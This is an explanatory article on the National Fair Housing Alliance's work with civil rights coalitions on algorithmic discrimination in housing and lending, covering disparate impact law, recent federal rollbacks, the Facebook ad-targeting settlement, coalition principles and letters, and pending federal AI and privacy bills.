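# The National Fair Housing Alliance in civil rights coalitions on technology and algorithmic accountability

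## The National Fair Housing Alliance and how it works with other groups

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), founded in 1988, is a civil rights organisation in Washington, D.C., that works against discrimination in housing, lending and home insurance in the United States. Part of its work concerns automated decision systems. These are software, from scoring formulas to machine-learning models, that makes or informs decisions about people, such as who gets a flat, or who gets a mortgage and at what rate. NFHA often works on these issues with other groups, including the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large coalition of national civil rights organisations. Together they write to government, support federal bills and comment on draft regulations.

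NFHA is mainly a membership body. Its president, Lisa Rice, described it as the trade association for more than 170 fair housing groups in *Artificial Intelligence and Housing* (2024), her testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), a filing with the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), gives a figure of more than 200, though that count includes individuals. The core members are local nonprofits that take complaints from people who believe a landlord, lender or insurer has discriminated against them. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), these groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before, and more than 55 percent concerned disability. The drop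 is weak evidence about the level of discrimination, because attempts to cut federal funding had forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce services. Many members depend on HUD grants. In August 2026 a federal judge found that HUD had failed to justify its overhaul of a long-standing fair-housing grant programme, as Williams reported in *Judge blocks HUD overhaul of fair housing grants* (2026).

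The national office litigates, lobbies, trains lenders and runs a Responsible AI Lab. It worked on algorithms before it had the lab. Rice told the subcommittee that NFHA had first focused on credit and insurance scores and on underwriting and pricing models, and had reached early settlements with Prudential, State Farm, Nationwide and Allstate. NFHA concluded from a later case against Facebook that it needed its own technical staff, and it hired researchers and engineers under the AI scientist Michael Akinwumi. In 2022 he, Rice and a colleague published a framework for auditing algorithms in housing and lending. The group also works on data privacy, explanations for automated decisions, reliability, and when a person should decide instead of a machine.

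NFHA's broad definition of AI covers any computerised mechanism that finds patterns in data, analyses data by logic or fixed rules, or generates patterns. This includes rule-based credit scores like the one Fair, Isaac and Company built in 1958, so when NFHA signs a letter about "AI", it is concerned with old scoring formulas as well as chatbots.

### The two statutes

Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968, a week after Martin Luther King Jr. was assassinated. The act prohibits discrimination in selling, renting or financing housing, and in related activities, based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin (HUD, 2026). Twenty years later Congress added an enforcement system that requires HUD to investigate every housing discrimination complaint it receives. People can also sue without first filing a complaint with HUD.

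The Equal Credit Opportunity Act followed in 1974 and at first covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. The act applies to business loans as well as consumer credit. Its detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Board wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011.

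The Fair Housing Act covers tenant-screening software, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers models that price car loans, and both laws cover mortgage models.

### Treatment, impact and proxies

In discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. Disparate impact means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a policy or model that appears neutral. Some statutes prohibit this unless the policy or model is adequately justified.

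In a hypothetical example, a landlord buys a screening product that rejects anyone with an eviction filing in the past five years. Of 500 white applicants, 50 have such a filing, as do 150 of 500 Black applicants. The product therefore approves 90 percent of the white applicants and 70 percent of the Black applicants. Checking only Black applicants would be disparate treatment, but this landlord checks everyone, so the open question is whether the product has a disparate impact. The approval rate for Black applicants is about 78 percent of the rate for white applicants, slightly below the four-fifths threshold that employment regulators have long used as a rough warning sign.

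The gap alone does not decide the case. Under the HUD rule that NFHA defended in its 2026 comments, a claim goes through three steps:

1. The tenant must show that the practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The landlord can answer that the practice is necessary to a substantial, legitimate interest, such as getting the rent paid.
3. The tenant can still win by identifying another practice that serves the interest with less discriminatory effect.

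Suppose that counting only court judgments from the past two years predicts missed rent as well as the five-year rule does, and rejects 20 white and 40 Black applicants. The approval rates would be 96 percent for white applicants and 92 percent for Black applicants, and the five-year rule would be hard to defend.

A proxy is a variable, such as a postcode, that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are correlated. The developer might drop eviction records and train a model on past tenants' payments, with postcode among the inputs but not race. If 400 of the 500 Black applicants and 50 of the 500 white applicants live in three postcodes that the model marks down, it penalizes 80 percent of the Black applicants and 10 percent of the white applicants. A developer who chose postcode in order to keep Black tenants out has committed disparate treatment indirectly. But if the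 model gave weight to postcode because it correlated with late payment, there may be no intent to prove, and only a disparate impact claim is likely to apply. Much of NFHA's technology work depends on the disparate impact doctrine for this reason.

Gaps in the data cause the same problem in credit scores. Rice argued that mainstream banks cluster in white neighbourhoods, while payday and subprime lenders cluster in communities of colour and often do not report on-time payments to the credit bureaus. Borrowers who paid on time then appear to have no credit history. She said roughly a third of Black and Latino people have no credit score.

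### Federal enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped using disparate impact. The change began on 23 April 2025, when President Trump told them in an executive order to eliminate it "to the maximum degree possible". OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025) reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many banks, removed the concept from its examination manual that August. Its examiners now look only for disparate treatment. In a September memo, HUD directed staff towards cases of intentional discrimination. In December the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money, according to *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a guide from the National Apartment Association, a landlord group.

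HUD adopted the three-step test by regulation in 2013 and tried to revise it in 2020, but a court blocked the revision, and HUD restored the test in 2023, according to Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. In January 2026, HUD proposed to delete the regulation and leave the matter to the courts. NFHA responded that deletion would also remove the standards HUD uses to investigate complaints, and that HUD was already declining to pursue such cases. The repeal was still a proposal in August 2026, when HUD (2026) extended it to its Title VI rules and took comments until 9 October.

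The CFPB went further, issuing a final rule dated 22 April 2026. The rule states that the credit act contains no "effects test", the older name for disparate impact. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and it all but ends for-profit lenders' special purpose credit programmes, which direct credit to groups that have particular difficulty getting it. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a National Consumer Law Center guide for consumer lawyers, sets out the new wording on proxies, under which a neutral criterion counts only if someone "designed or applied" it with the intention of favouring or disfavouring people by protected characteristic. On that reading, the credit act would not prohibit the postcode model above unless someone meant it to sort by race.

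NFHA and three co-plaintiffs sued on 27 May 2026. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they argue that the act's phrase "on the basis of" is the effects-based language the Supreme Court relied on in its leading employment case of 1971, and that Congress declined in 1995 and 1997 to pass bills limiting the act to intentional discrimination. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, reports that briefing runs to 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the plaintiffs may well lose there. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers brought a second suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

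The FTC, the consumer protection agency, made the government's fullest case against the doctrine in its 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*. The commissioners argue that almost every policy affects groups differently, so a firm that fears liability will balance its outcomes by race, which is itself discrimination. They add that the business-necessity defence protects firms poorly in practice, and that intentional discrimination remains actionable even when a firm hides it behind a neutral rule. They also argue that the statistics are often unsound, and they list the four-fifths rule among the suspect methods. The FTC adopted the statement by two votes to none. It will also bring no discrimination claims of any kind under its general power over unfair practices.

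NFHA replies that under the three-step test, a disparity only opens the inquiry and creates no presumption. This answers the complaint that everything has a disparate impact, but it is a weaker response to the worry that firms will behave too cautiously. On that point, NFHA cites the Supreme Court's observation in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that decades of disparate-impact liability in most appeals courts had not led to "dire consequences". The Court also held in that case that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, though a plaintiff must show a strong causal link between the policy and the disparity. No agency can undo that holding. The Court has never decided whether the credit act also covers disparate impact, so NFHA has a much stronger legal basis for such claims against a tenant-screening company than against a car lender.

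Private plaintiffs can therefore still bring disparate-impact claims over housing and mortgages, and state law provides some further protection. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Industry is also challenging state rules. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

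### The Leadership Conference and Rice's posts there

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights was founded in 1950 and has more than 200 national member organisations. In September 2023, it and its sister body, the Leadership Conference Education Fund, launched a joint project for research and advocacy on AI, privacy, the conduct of technology companies and broadband access. The Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology* page lists, among the project's publications, a January 2026 paper on disparate impact in AI and a March 2026 paper on tenant screening. Both topics are close to NFHA's own work.

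Rice is a personal link between the two organisations. A Leadership Conference letterhead from 2021 lists her as a board member. Her undated biography on the Center for Civil Rights and Technology website also places her on the board and mentions a 2024 award, so she held the seat in that year or later. It is uncertain whether she still holds it in late 2026. In April 2024 Axios reported her appointment to the Center's advisory council, alongside the heads of UnidosUS and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and several academics.

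These posts let Rice express her views when the coalition sets its priorities, but they do not commit NFHA to what the coalition publishes. A letter on Leadership Conference letterhead may list her among the directors in the margin even if NFHA has not signed it.

### Forms of joint work

NFHA's own position is clearest when it leads a coalition. The lead group normally drafts the text and chooses the arguments, so when NFHA leads, a reader can take the document as its view and as a sign of where it spends staff time. For example, the February 2026 comments to HUD open with NFHA's name and then refer to "the undersigned" organisations. The same is true when NFHA co-leads, as it did with a coalition of 27 organisations in September 2026, though the text may then reflect compromises between partners.

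One or a few organisations draft a sign-on letter, and others join by adding their names. NFHA's signature shows that it found the whole text acceptable, but not that it wrote any of the text or cares equally about every demand.

An endorsement is narrower. It is a public statement of support for a named bill, usually on a list that the bill's sponsor publishes. It applies to one version of the bill in one Congress. Sponsors often reintroduce a bill with changes, and support for an earlier version does not automatically carry over.

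Joint comments on a proposed regulation have legal weight because an agency must respond to significant comments, and a court can set aside the rule if the agency does not. Comments can therefore lay the groundwork for a lawsuit months later. The CFPB received more than 60,000 comments on its credit proposal, and NFHA alleges in its lawsuit, among other claims, that the bureau dismissed the substantial ones.

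Groups that sue together must show that the rule injures them, but they need less agreement on wider aims. Two of NFHA's co-plaintiffs are companies: BLDS, a statistical consultancy, and SolasAI, which sells software for detecting and reducing bias in credit models. Their interest in the outcome is partly commercial, as both say they have lost work because lenders now need less fair-lending analysis.

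When Rice testified in January 2024, she spoke for NFHA alone. Such testimony is the best guide to what NFHA thinks when it doesn't have to accommodate partners, although the committee chooses the subject and the witnesses.

A missing name is much harder to interpret. The drafters may not have asked NFHA to sign, the deadline may have been too short for internal approval, or the subject may have seemed remote from housing. NFHA is not a plaintiff in the National Urban League's October lawsuit, but it is fighting the same regulation in another court. It is also missing from the published signatories of the Civil Rights Principles of 2014 and 2020, but in 2021 it signed a coalition letter based on them. Establishing that NFHA opposed something would require a statement of opposition from NFHA.

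## The Civil Rights Principles of 2014 and 2020 and the appeals to government in 2021

### The Ford forum and the 2014 Principles

The coalition that NFHA worked with in 2021 grew out of the "Table", a forum the Ford Foundation created in 2011 where its civil rights grantees could meet technology and media groups. Ford had become concerned in 2010 about unaccountable automated decisions on jobs, housing and credit, and few advocacy groups had the expertise to respond. The Table began with ten members and grew to more than 30, according to the foundation's *Lessons from the Table*. The Leadership Conference Education Fund hosted its monthly meetings in Washington.

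Members spent much of the early period getting to know each other. Ford commissioned polling, with members' input, on surprise phone bills and the price of calls from prison. In 2012 it brought members to rural Maine for a retreat. Consultants later helped them draft joint statements. By 2018 the Table had working groups on policing technology, immigration surveillance, broadband and commercial data, among other subjects, but none specifically on housing. NFHA is not among the members the Ford Foundation names.

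In January 2014 President Obama ordered a 90-day review of "big data", the phrase then in use for very large datasets and the methods of drawing predictions from them. Fourteen groups published their principles on 27 February, about six weeks into the review. The Leadership Conference's *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014) presents this as the first public statement by national civil rights organisations on privacy and big data. The groups set out five aims in *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data* (2014):

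1. **Stop high-tech profiling.** Surveillance tools need clear limits and robust audits.
2. **Ensure fairness in automated decisions.** The test is a system's effect on real people, and independent review may be necessary.
3. **Preserve constitutional principles.** Police need warrants and independent oversight, and government databases must not weaken privacy or freedom of association.
4. **Enhance individual control of personal information.** People should have a meaningful say over what companies collect and share about them.
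5. **Protect people from inaccurate data.** Anyone facing an important decision should be able to see the data behind it and correct mistakes.

The principle on automated decisions comes close to the idea of disparate impact without using the term. The groups warned that a system "blind to the preexisting disparities" between communities can easily reinforce them. Their examples were employment, health, education and lending. The list was illustrative, and lending includes mortgages, but it did not mention housing itself or tenant screening.

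The review's final report, the White House's *Big Data* (2014), published on 1 May, gave housing more prominence. It listed housing first among the fields in which big data could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections". It recommended that the Justice Department, the FTC, the CFPB and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) learn to detect discriminatory uses of data and plan how to investigate them, but did not name HUD. The Leadership Conference's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Privacy* (2014) welcomed that recommendation and highlighted a passage on how civil rights groups could use data mining themselves to prove discrimination, which is close to what NFHA later hired engineers to do.

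It is hard to tell how much the Principles influenced the report. They appear in a footnote to a sentence about digital "redlining", a reference to banks' old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Coalition letters later mentioned the footnote and the finding on civil rights together, which suggests a closer link than the report shows. The coalition did have access to the reviewers, who met most of the 14 signatories, and Corrine Yu of the Leadership Conference led a session on the Principles at one of the review's conferences. NFHA is not on the published list of groups the reviewers met.

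### The 2020 revision

Twenty-six groups released a new version of the principles on 21 October 2020. Open MIC, one of the signatories, gives the full text in *Civil Rights Leaders Announce Principles to Protect Civil Rights and Technology* (2020). The groups kept the subjects of profiling, automated decisions, constitutional protections and personal information. They added two principles: technology should actively serve people who have historically suffered discrimination, and systems should be transparent and accountable, with a fair appeals process wherever a technology has serious consequences for people.

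In the 2020 principles, housing now appears among the examples of automated decisions, along with immigration and the criminal legal system. The groups also hardened their position on whether to use such tools at all. In 2014 they had asked for limits, audits and review, assuming these could make a system acceptable. In 2020 they wrote that some surveillance technologies "should simply never be deployed", and that in many high-stakes decisions it is best not to use automated tools. They did not explain how to identify those decisions. This omission is serious for housing because the usual alternative to a screening model is a landlord's own judgment, which has a long history of discrimination that predates software.

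In 2020, the groups relied less on individual control of personal data and more on legal limits for companies. They also dropped the separate principle on inaccurate data. The 2020 text provides for information about what data an organisation holds and a way to appeal, but it no longer includes an explicit right to correct errors. This is a loss for renters, because a screening company can match an applicant to a stranger's court record.

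All but two of the 14 original signatories, the National Urban League and the NOW Foundation, signed again, some under new names. New signatories included the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and Upturn, a research and advocacy group that studies technology and inequality. NFHA is not on the 2014 list, the 2020 list or any known later one, most likely because it was not a member of the Table. Ford's list of members includes all 14 signatories of 2014, or their sister organisations, and nearly all the signatories of 2020.

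### NFHA's case against Facebook

During these years NFHA fought algorithmic discrimination mainly through the courts. On 27 March 2018, NFHA and three local fair housing groups, from New York, Miami and San Antonio, sued Facebook over the tools advertisers used to choose who saw housing ads. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Facebook Settlement* (2019) describes menus that let advertisers exclude African Americans, Hispanics or Asian Americans, but not white people. Advertisers could also select users by age or sex, or draw a narrow area on a map. Another tool, Lookalike Audience, found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, so a landlord with mostly white tenants might reach mostly white users without asking for them.

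Facebook asked the court to move or dismiss the case, then settled in March 2019 without admitting liability. Under the National Fair Housing Alliance and Facebook's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019), it paid the plaintiffs $1.95 million and gave them $500,000 in advertising credit. It also agreed to route housing advertisements through a separate system with fewer options:

- Advertisers could no longer target by ZIP code (the American postcode), age or gender.
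- An audience chosen by town or address had to cover a radius of at least 15 miles.
- Facebook had to remove targeting categories that described a protected group or appeared to be associated with one.
- The Lookalike tool could no longer use age, gender, religious views or ZIP code, though it could still use much of people's online behaviour.

The location rules address proxies, since a circle 30 miles across usually includes a mix of neighbourhoods. Facebook also agreed to create a page where anyone could search housing advertisements, including those not targeted at them. The plaintiffs could place test advertisements to check compliance, and NFHA would meet the company every six months. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Facebook* records that the court approved the deal on 29 March 2019, for a term of three years from the launch of the new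 system.

The settlement controlled what advertisers could choose but did much less about the software that decides who in the chosen audience sees an advertisement. Facebook promised to study that software for possible bias and discuss the results.

NFHA's case was one of several that Facebook settled together. *Facebook to Block Discriminatory Ads in 'Historic' Legal Accord* (Eidelson and Frier, 2019) reports that the company thanked both NFHA and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had sued over similar practices. The ACLU had signed the 2014 Principles, so the case brought NFHA closer to the coalition. Meanwhile, coalition members called for civil rights protections in privacy law in a February 2019 letter. *Civil society groups call on officials to include civil rights protections* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2019) reproduces part of it.

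### The July 2021 letter and memos

NFHA joined four coalition documents in 2021, three of which formed a package sent to the new Biden administration in July. Twenty-seven signatories sent the covering letter, the ACLU's *Centering Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence and Technology Policy* (2021), to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They cited both sets of Principles and complained that the office had appointed nobody with a civil rights background to its new task force on AI research.

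Three memos with concrete requests accompanied the letter, each with different signatories. NFHA signed the housing memo and the ACLU's *Addressing Technology's Role in Financial Services Discrimination* (2021), but not the hiring memo, which was the only one the Leadership Conference signed. The other signatories of the housing memo were Upturn, the ACLU, the Lawyers' Committee, the National Consumer Law Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology and a privacy centre at Georgetown University.

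Upturn's *Addressing Technology's Role in Housing Discrimination* went to HUD, the CFPB, the FTC and the Justice Department. Upturn led the work and lists NFHA among the "signatories and contributors", so it is unclear how much NFHA wrote. The groups argued that HUD could not wait for complaints, because people seldom find out that software has discriminated against them. They asked HUD to develop ways of testing digital systems, and to advise companies to audit their models from design onwards and adopt less discriminatory alternatives. They also wanted companies to keep enough documentation for outside audits.

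The groups asked HUD to address a problem in advertising that the Facebook settlement had left unresolved. Even when an advertiser chooses an entire region as its audience, the platform's delivery software can show the advertisement mostly to people of one race or sex. The groups wanted HUD to make clear that the platform itself can be liable when this happens with housing advertisements.

The longest part of the memo is about tenant screening. In 2016 HUD had advised that landlords cannot justify rejecting everyone with a criminal record. The groups asked HUD to tighten that guidance and extend it to eviction records and credit reports. They wrote that landlords file about three million eviction cases a year, but few end in a judgment for the landlord at trial. Many tenants settle and stay, or lose by default because they never received notice or had no lawyer. This is a good reason to distrust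 a filing alone, but it does not establish how well filings predict missed rent. The memo gives no figures on that link, which a landlord would rely on to defend a screening policy.

Upturn and its partners also asked the FTC and the CFPB to warn tenant screening companies against matching court records to applicants by name alone, omitting the outcome of a case, or reporting sealed records. They asked the FTC to study the whole screening industry by using its power to demand written answers from companies. They wanted HUD and the Justice Department to open cases on their own initiative, and they wanted HUD to advise local governments to limit what landlords may consider and to end digital surveillance of tenants.

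### The October letter to Susan Rice

On 27 October 2021 the Leadership Conference sent a broader letter to Susan Rice, who directed the White House Domestic Policy Council. More than 80 organisations signed, including NFHA, whose president, Lisa Rice, was on the Leadership Conference's board. The signatories recounted the history of the 2014 Principles, listed all six from 2020, and argued that President Biden's January 2021 order on racial equity was "entirely consistent" with them (Leadership Conference, 2021). NFHA had not signed the Principles, but it endorsed this letter promoting them.

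The signatories complained that the administration still had no public agenda on civil rights and AI, and that President Trump's earlier AI orders remained in force. They asked Susan Rice to:

- assess how technology reinforces inequity, and help agencies write policies and rules in response;
- consult civil rights groups, consumer advocates, unions and affected communities;
- fund research on preventing discrimination and on using AI to advance equity;
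- make sure that federal and federally funded programmes that use AI comply with anti-discrimination law.

The first three requests closely follow the July letter, while the one on federal programmes was new. Housing hardly appears outside a footnote citing HUD's complaint against Facebook, so the July memo is a much better guide to what NFHA wanted.

### What the government did

On 8 October, nearly three weeks before the letter to Susan Rice, two leaders of the science office publicly called for an AI bill of rights. The letter to Rice therefore cannot have prompted the idea, but the July letter, which both leaders had received, may have influenced them. The White House's *Listening to the American People* describes a yearlong consultation with the public, companies and experts.

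The result was the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), published that October. Its five principles overlap heavily with the 2020 Principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The Blueprint is expressly "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". In a press release, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2022) predicted that the Blueprint would encourage developers to look for less discriminatory models in credit scoring and tenant screening, but said much would depend on how widely people applied it. The Leadership Conference's *AI Bill of Rights Blueprint Can Protect Individuals from Bias and Discrimination* (2022) made the same point about implementation.

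The administration had also created a committee of agencies on AI and equity by July 2022. That month, the ACLU's *Recommendations to the Interagency Policy Committee on AI and Equity* (2022) repeated the requests for broader tenant-screening guidance and an FTC study, which evidently had still not been met a year after the housing memo. The document came from a working group of advocates that did not list its members, so NFHA's part in it is unknown. Agencies had acted faster on employment. The EEOC and the Justice Department had issued guidance on hiring algorithms and disability in May 2022, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022).

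In a June 2023 letter published by Asian Americans Advancing Justice (2023), civil rights groups asked the White House to have its budget office make the Blueprint binding on agencies. The following month, Lisa Rice and the heads of Upturn and the Leadership Conference discussed AI with Vice President Harris, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023).

HUD issued guidance on tenant screening and targeted housing advertisements on 2 May 2024 (LeadingAge, *HUD Guidance on AI Use*), almost three years after the housing memo. In announcing it, HUD warned that a platform's ad delivery, as well as an advertiser's targeting, can violate the Fair Housing Act. This was close to what NFHA and its partners had requested. HUD also recommended monitoring the outcomes of housing campaigns for discrimination (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Issues Guidance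 on Applicability of the Fair Housing Act*, 2024). HUD attributed the guidance to President Biden's October 2023 order on AI and to a White House plan for renters' rights, so the memo was at most one influence among several.

Little of this has practical effect in late 2026. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the Blueprint is now on an archived website. HUD is unlikely to act on a delivery algorithm that skews by accident, because it has told its staff to focus on intentional discrimination. The Facebook settlement had a more lasting effect, because a later agreement between the Justice Department and Meta, Facebook's parent company, required Meta to maintain the searchable library of housing advertisements.

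Some of the officials involved have moved to the coalition. Alondra Nelson received the July 2021 letter as deputy director of the science office, later led the office, and then became a senior adviser at the Leadership Conference. She and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Blueprint, sit with Lisa Rice on the advisory council of the Center for Civil Rights and Technology.

### NFHA's own principles of 2026

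NFHA published its own principles, *NFHA's AI Policy Principles*, on 13 July 2026. It uses them to assess AI bills and guide its work on regulation. The eight headings spell "AI PLACES".

| NFHA, 2026 | What NFHA wants | Nearest match in the 2020 Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Compliance with civil rights and consumer law from design through to updates | Judging automated decisions by their impact |
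| Infrastructure | Community-led siting of AI facilities, local benefits, no added housing or utility costs | None |
| Protection | Limits on collecting, selling and using consumer data | Responsible use of personal information |
| Liability | Legal duties for developers, deployers, vendors and users according to their roles | Accountability in general terms |
| Autonomy | Disclosure, and a right to refuse AI processing without penalty | Transparency and appeals, but no right to refuse |
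| Concentration | Antitrust scrutiny of acquisitions, and room for small firms | None |
| Enforcement | Powers and resources for agencies, individuals and private groups | Enforcement in general terms |
| Safety | Independent audits of all AI models before deployment | Audits of surveillance tools |

The shared principles are mainly privacy, transparency and judging systems by their effects. NFHA uses more legal language, naming disparate treatment, disparate impact and proxy discrimination, none of which the 2020 groups named. It also opposes regulatory rollbacks that narrow civil rights law, which is consistent with its lawsuit against the CFPB. The resources it demands for private enforcement groups would benefit its own members.

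Liability by role addresses a common problem in tenant screening, where a landlord can blame the vendor's score for a rejection and the vendor can say the landlord made the decision. NFHA wants the law to assign duties to each in advance, and to require records of how a system was trained, built and monitored so that a court can determine who was at fault.

The demand for audits is the most ambitious of the new elements. It covers all AI models, "not only frontier models" (the most capable general-purpose systems). NFHA elsewhere counts simple rule-based credit scores as AI. If that definition applies here, a small lender would need an independent audit before using even a basic scorecard. This could become the kind of barrier to entry that NFHA wants to remove under its heading on concentration. Scaling the audit requirement to the stakes of the decision would reduce the conflict, but NFHA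 does not propose this.

NFHA also left out some of the 2020 text. It has no principle on police surveillance or search warrants, which are remote from its work, and it does not call for abandoning any type of tool. Instead, it would let a person decline automated processing and ask for a human-driven alternative. That would help a renter who knows about the software and is willing to object, but the landlord could keep using it for everyone else.

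## Federal bills on algorithms and data privacy

Since 2019, members of Congress have proposed several bills that would write parts of the coalition's principles into law. Congress has passed none of them. NFHA has asked for much of what the bills contain, but mostly without backing a particular bill.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019. Revised versions followed in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The latest, the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), would direct the FTC to make large companies carry out impact assessments, which are documented studies of how an automated decision system affects people, including whether the effects differ between groups.

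The duty applies to "critical decisions", which significantly affect a person's access to important services or the cost and terms of those services. These include decisions about housing, mortgages and other financial services, employment, education, healthcare and utilities. Any software or process counts as an automated decision system if its computed results are a basis for a decision, so the term covers old points-based credit scores.

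The bill covers a company that uses such systems for critical decisions if it meets any one of these tests:

- Its average annual receipts exceed $50 million.
- Its equity value exceeds $250 million.
- It uses identifying information about more than a million consumers, households or devices to develop or run such systems.

Suppliers to these companies face a lower threshold of $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity. A national landlord and its screening vendor would usually both have duties, while someone letting out 20 flats would not. The bill applies only to companies under the FTC's general jurisdiction, which leaves a large gap in mortgage lending because banks and federal credit unions are excluded.

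A company would assess a system before launch and keep assessing it afterwards. It would first review the process being replaced, including any known harms. It would then test the new system in trials and in use, and compare results by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics where it has the information. It could estimate missing characteristics from proxies such as ZIP codes, although these can also cause discrimination. The company would also consult affected groups where possible, record where its data came from, and check whether people can opt out or appeal.

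If the assessment shows a likely serious harm, the company must try to remove or reduce it. A company that leaves the harm in place must document a "compelling interest" and explain why nothing else would serve that interest. This resembles the later steps of a disparate-impact case, except that the company judges itself. Many duties apply only "to the extent possible", and a company can record that it skipped a test because the demographic data were too sensitive to collect.

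The company would keep the full assessment and send the FTC a summary before launch and then every year, including any differences in performance between groups. A public repository would name the company and describe the decision, the data sources, the kinds of metrics used and any way to appeal. It would not have to include the differences between groups, so a renter could learn from it that a landlord uses screening software, but not whether the software rejects Black applicants more often.

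The FTC could penalise violations as unfair or deceptive practices, and state attorneys general could sue, but the bill creates no right for individuals to do so. It would give the FTC at least 75 more staff and two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years later. The FTC has renounced disparate impact and could write those rules narrowly.

LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), a page tracking the House version, lists 31 sponsors, all Democrats, and no action after the bill went to committee in September 2025. LegiScan shows that the Senate version is also in committee. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

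NFHA is not on the sponsors' lists of endorsers for the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2022, 2023 or 2025. The Office of U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) lists 16 supporters, and the Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2025) lists six. The Leadership Conference is also missing from both, so NFHA's absence is not unusual among its partners. Some groups have backed the bill consistently. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, for example, says it has supported the bill since the first version in 2019 (EPIC, 2025).

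### Civil rights provisions in privacy bills

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill, mainly covered what companies may do with personal data, but it would also have barred them from using that data to discriminate in access to goods or services by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex or disability. Companies could still have used data to test their own systems for discrimination or to widen a pool of applicants. The largest data holders would have had to assess algorithms that posed a serious risk of harm, including disparate impact. A House committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it.

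The first version of its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, appeared in April 2024 with similar protections and a right to opt out of algorithms in major decisions, such as housing and credit decisions. In testimony for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Brody welcomed it, arguing that "privacy rights are civil rights". In June the drafters removed the ban on discrimination, the requirement to assess algorithms and the opt-out, reportedly to win over House Republican leaders. The Lawyers' Committee then urged members to vote against the bill. The House committee cancelled its vote on 27 June, and the bill died.

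Civil rights and privacy groups sent Congress coalition letters on privacy law in 2019, 2022 and 2024. It is unconfirmed whether NFHA signed any of them. NFHA did not include them in the list of its AI work that it gave House Democrats in August 2026, but it also left out the October 2021 letter to Susan Rice, which it did sign.

NFHA's clearest contribution on privacy is a paper with TechEquity Collaborative, an advocacy group concerned with technology and housing. *Privacy, Technology, and Fair Housing* (Holloway, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) addresses a conflict between two of the coalition's aims. If a company collects no data on race, it protects privacy but makes discrimination hard to detect. The paper proposes letting companies collect only the data they need for a stated purpose, with consent and technical safeguards for sensitive data used in discrimination tests. One of its examples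 is Airbnb, which used anonymised data to study bias on its platform after outside research found that hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively Black names. The 2022 bill's exception for self-testing was also meant to let companies use data to check for discrimination.

House Republicans began a new effort on 22 April 2026 with the SECURE Data Act, which Zweifel-Keegan and Botero describe in *SECURE Data Act* (2026) as the first major federal consumer privacy bill in years. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, writing on behalf of its Center for Civil Rights and Technology, gave its views in *Leadership Conference Letter to Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee* (2026), sent for a June hearing.

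### The AI Civil Rights Act

Senator Ed Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in September 2024, and sponsors reintroduced it in December 2025. It would bar developers and users of algorithms from discriminating in important decisions, including those on housing and credit. The 2024 text expressly covers disparate impact, using a test much like HUD's three-step test.

The developer would first check whether a system could plausibly cause harm. If so, the developer would have to hire an independent auditor to evaluate the system fully before release. The company using the system would review it every year and bring in an auditor if it found harm. The FTC, state officials and individuals could all sue.

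Markey's 2025 collection of supporting quotations includes none from NFHA. NFHA may still have endorsed the bill, since a group can do so without supplying a quotation.

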